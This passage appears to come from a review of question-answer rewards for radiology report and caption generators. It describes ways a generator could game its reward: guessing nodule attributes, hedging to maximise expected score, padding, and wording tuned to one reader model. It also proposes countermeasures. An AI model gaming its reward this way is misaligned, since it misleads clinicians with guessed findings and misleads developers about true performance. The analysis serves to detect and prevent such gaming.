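A benchmark with a fixed schema repeats questions about the same attributes, so a generator could learn to give every nodule a density, a margin and a shape, whether or not the scan shows them clearly. This would raise its CT-FineBench score, since a wrong guess scores no lower than an omission. Yuan and colleagues have built about 440,000 question-answer pairs from the training reports, using the same schema as the benchmark, but they have not trained a generator on them.

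A hedged statement such as "solid or partly solid nodule" might match either gold answer if the comparison is lenient. Vague statements can also be a safe choice. CT-FineBench gives half a point for "left lung" when the gold answer is "left lower lobe", so a generator that knows the side maximizes its expected score by naming the lobe only if it is more than 50% sure. This kind of gaming is hard to define because an uncertain radiologist could reasonably do the same.

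MedQPA-Gen offers weak evidence that rewards can affect how reports express uncertainty. Liang and colleagues used the generated reports to classify 14 chest conditions as present, absent or uncertain. For uncertain conditions, F1 fell from 0.52 before training to 0.49 after fine-tuning and 0.46 after either kind of reinforcement learning, although the paper describes improvement in all three categories. MedQPA's answers can only be positive, negative or not mentioned, so its reward has no separate category for conditions correctly described as "possible". But the decline began before the reward was used, and the results don't show whether the reports hedged too much or too little.

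**Wording that suits one reader.** A generator might learn phrases that its training reader understands unusually well, or repeat facts in the places where that reader tends to find answers. CapRL doesn't seem to have done this much, since its captions also helped train a vision model built on InternLM2.5, which comes from a different developer. But both CapRL papers use the same text-only reader in their caption tests, so those tests can't show how much of the gain depends on it.

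### Countermeasures

The only countermeasure with direct experimental support here is the length limit. Yang and colleagues add a separate reward for a caption of $L$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{len}}(L)=\begin{cases}1 & L\le 2048\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{L-2048}{1024} & 2048<L\le 3072\\[2pt] 0 & L>3072\end{cases}$$

It kept caption length stable, with similar results on the video benchmarks and about 9% faster text generation during training. But padding is not penalized below 2,048 tokens, which is far longer than most radiology reports. A report generator would need a much lower limit, preferably one that depends on how much there is to describe.

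Limiting length discourages padding but doesn't test whether the remaining statements are true, so the reward also has to check the candidate's own claims. *CCCaption* (2026) combines a reward for completeness, the share of the image's facts that the caption covers, with one for correctness, the share of the caption's facts that the image supports. A question-based version would add questions generated from the candidate to those generated from the reference.

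If all the questions come from one schema, the generator can learn that schema from the rewards even when it never sees the questions. To check for this, a developer could leave some attributes out of the training questions and test them afterwards. If reports improve on rewarded attributes such as margin and density but not on an omitted one such as shape, the generator has probably learned a checklist of the rewarded attributes.

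A second reader from another model family could be used to check for wording that suits only the first. If training raises the score with the first reader much more than with the second, part of the gain is specific to the first. The second reader should not be used in training, or the generator may adapt to it as well. Both readers can also share weaknesses, so people still need to rate a sample of the texts against the scans.
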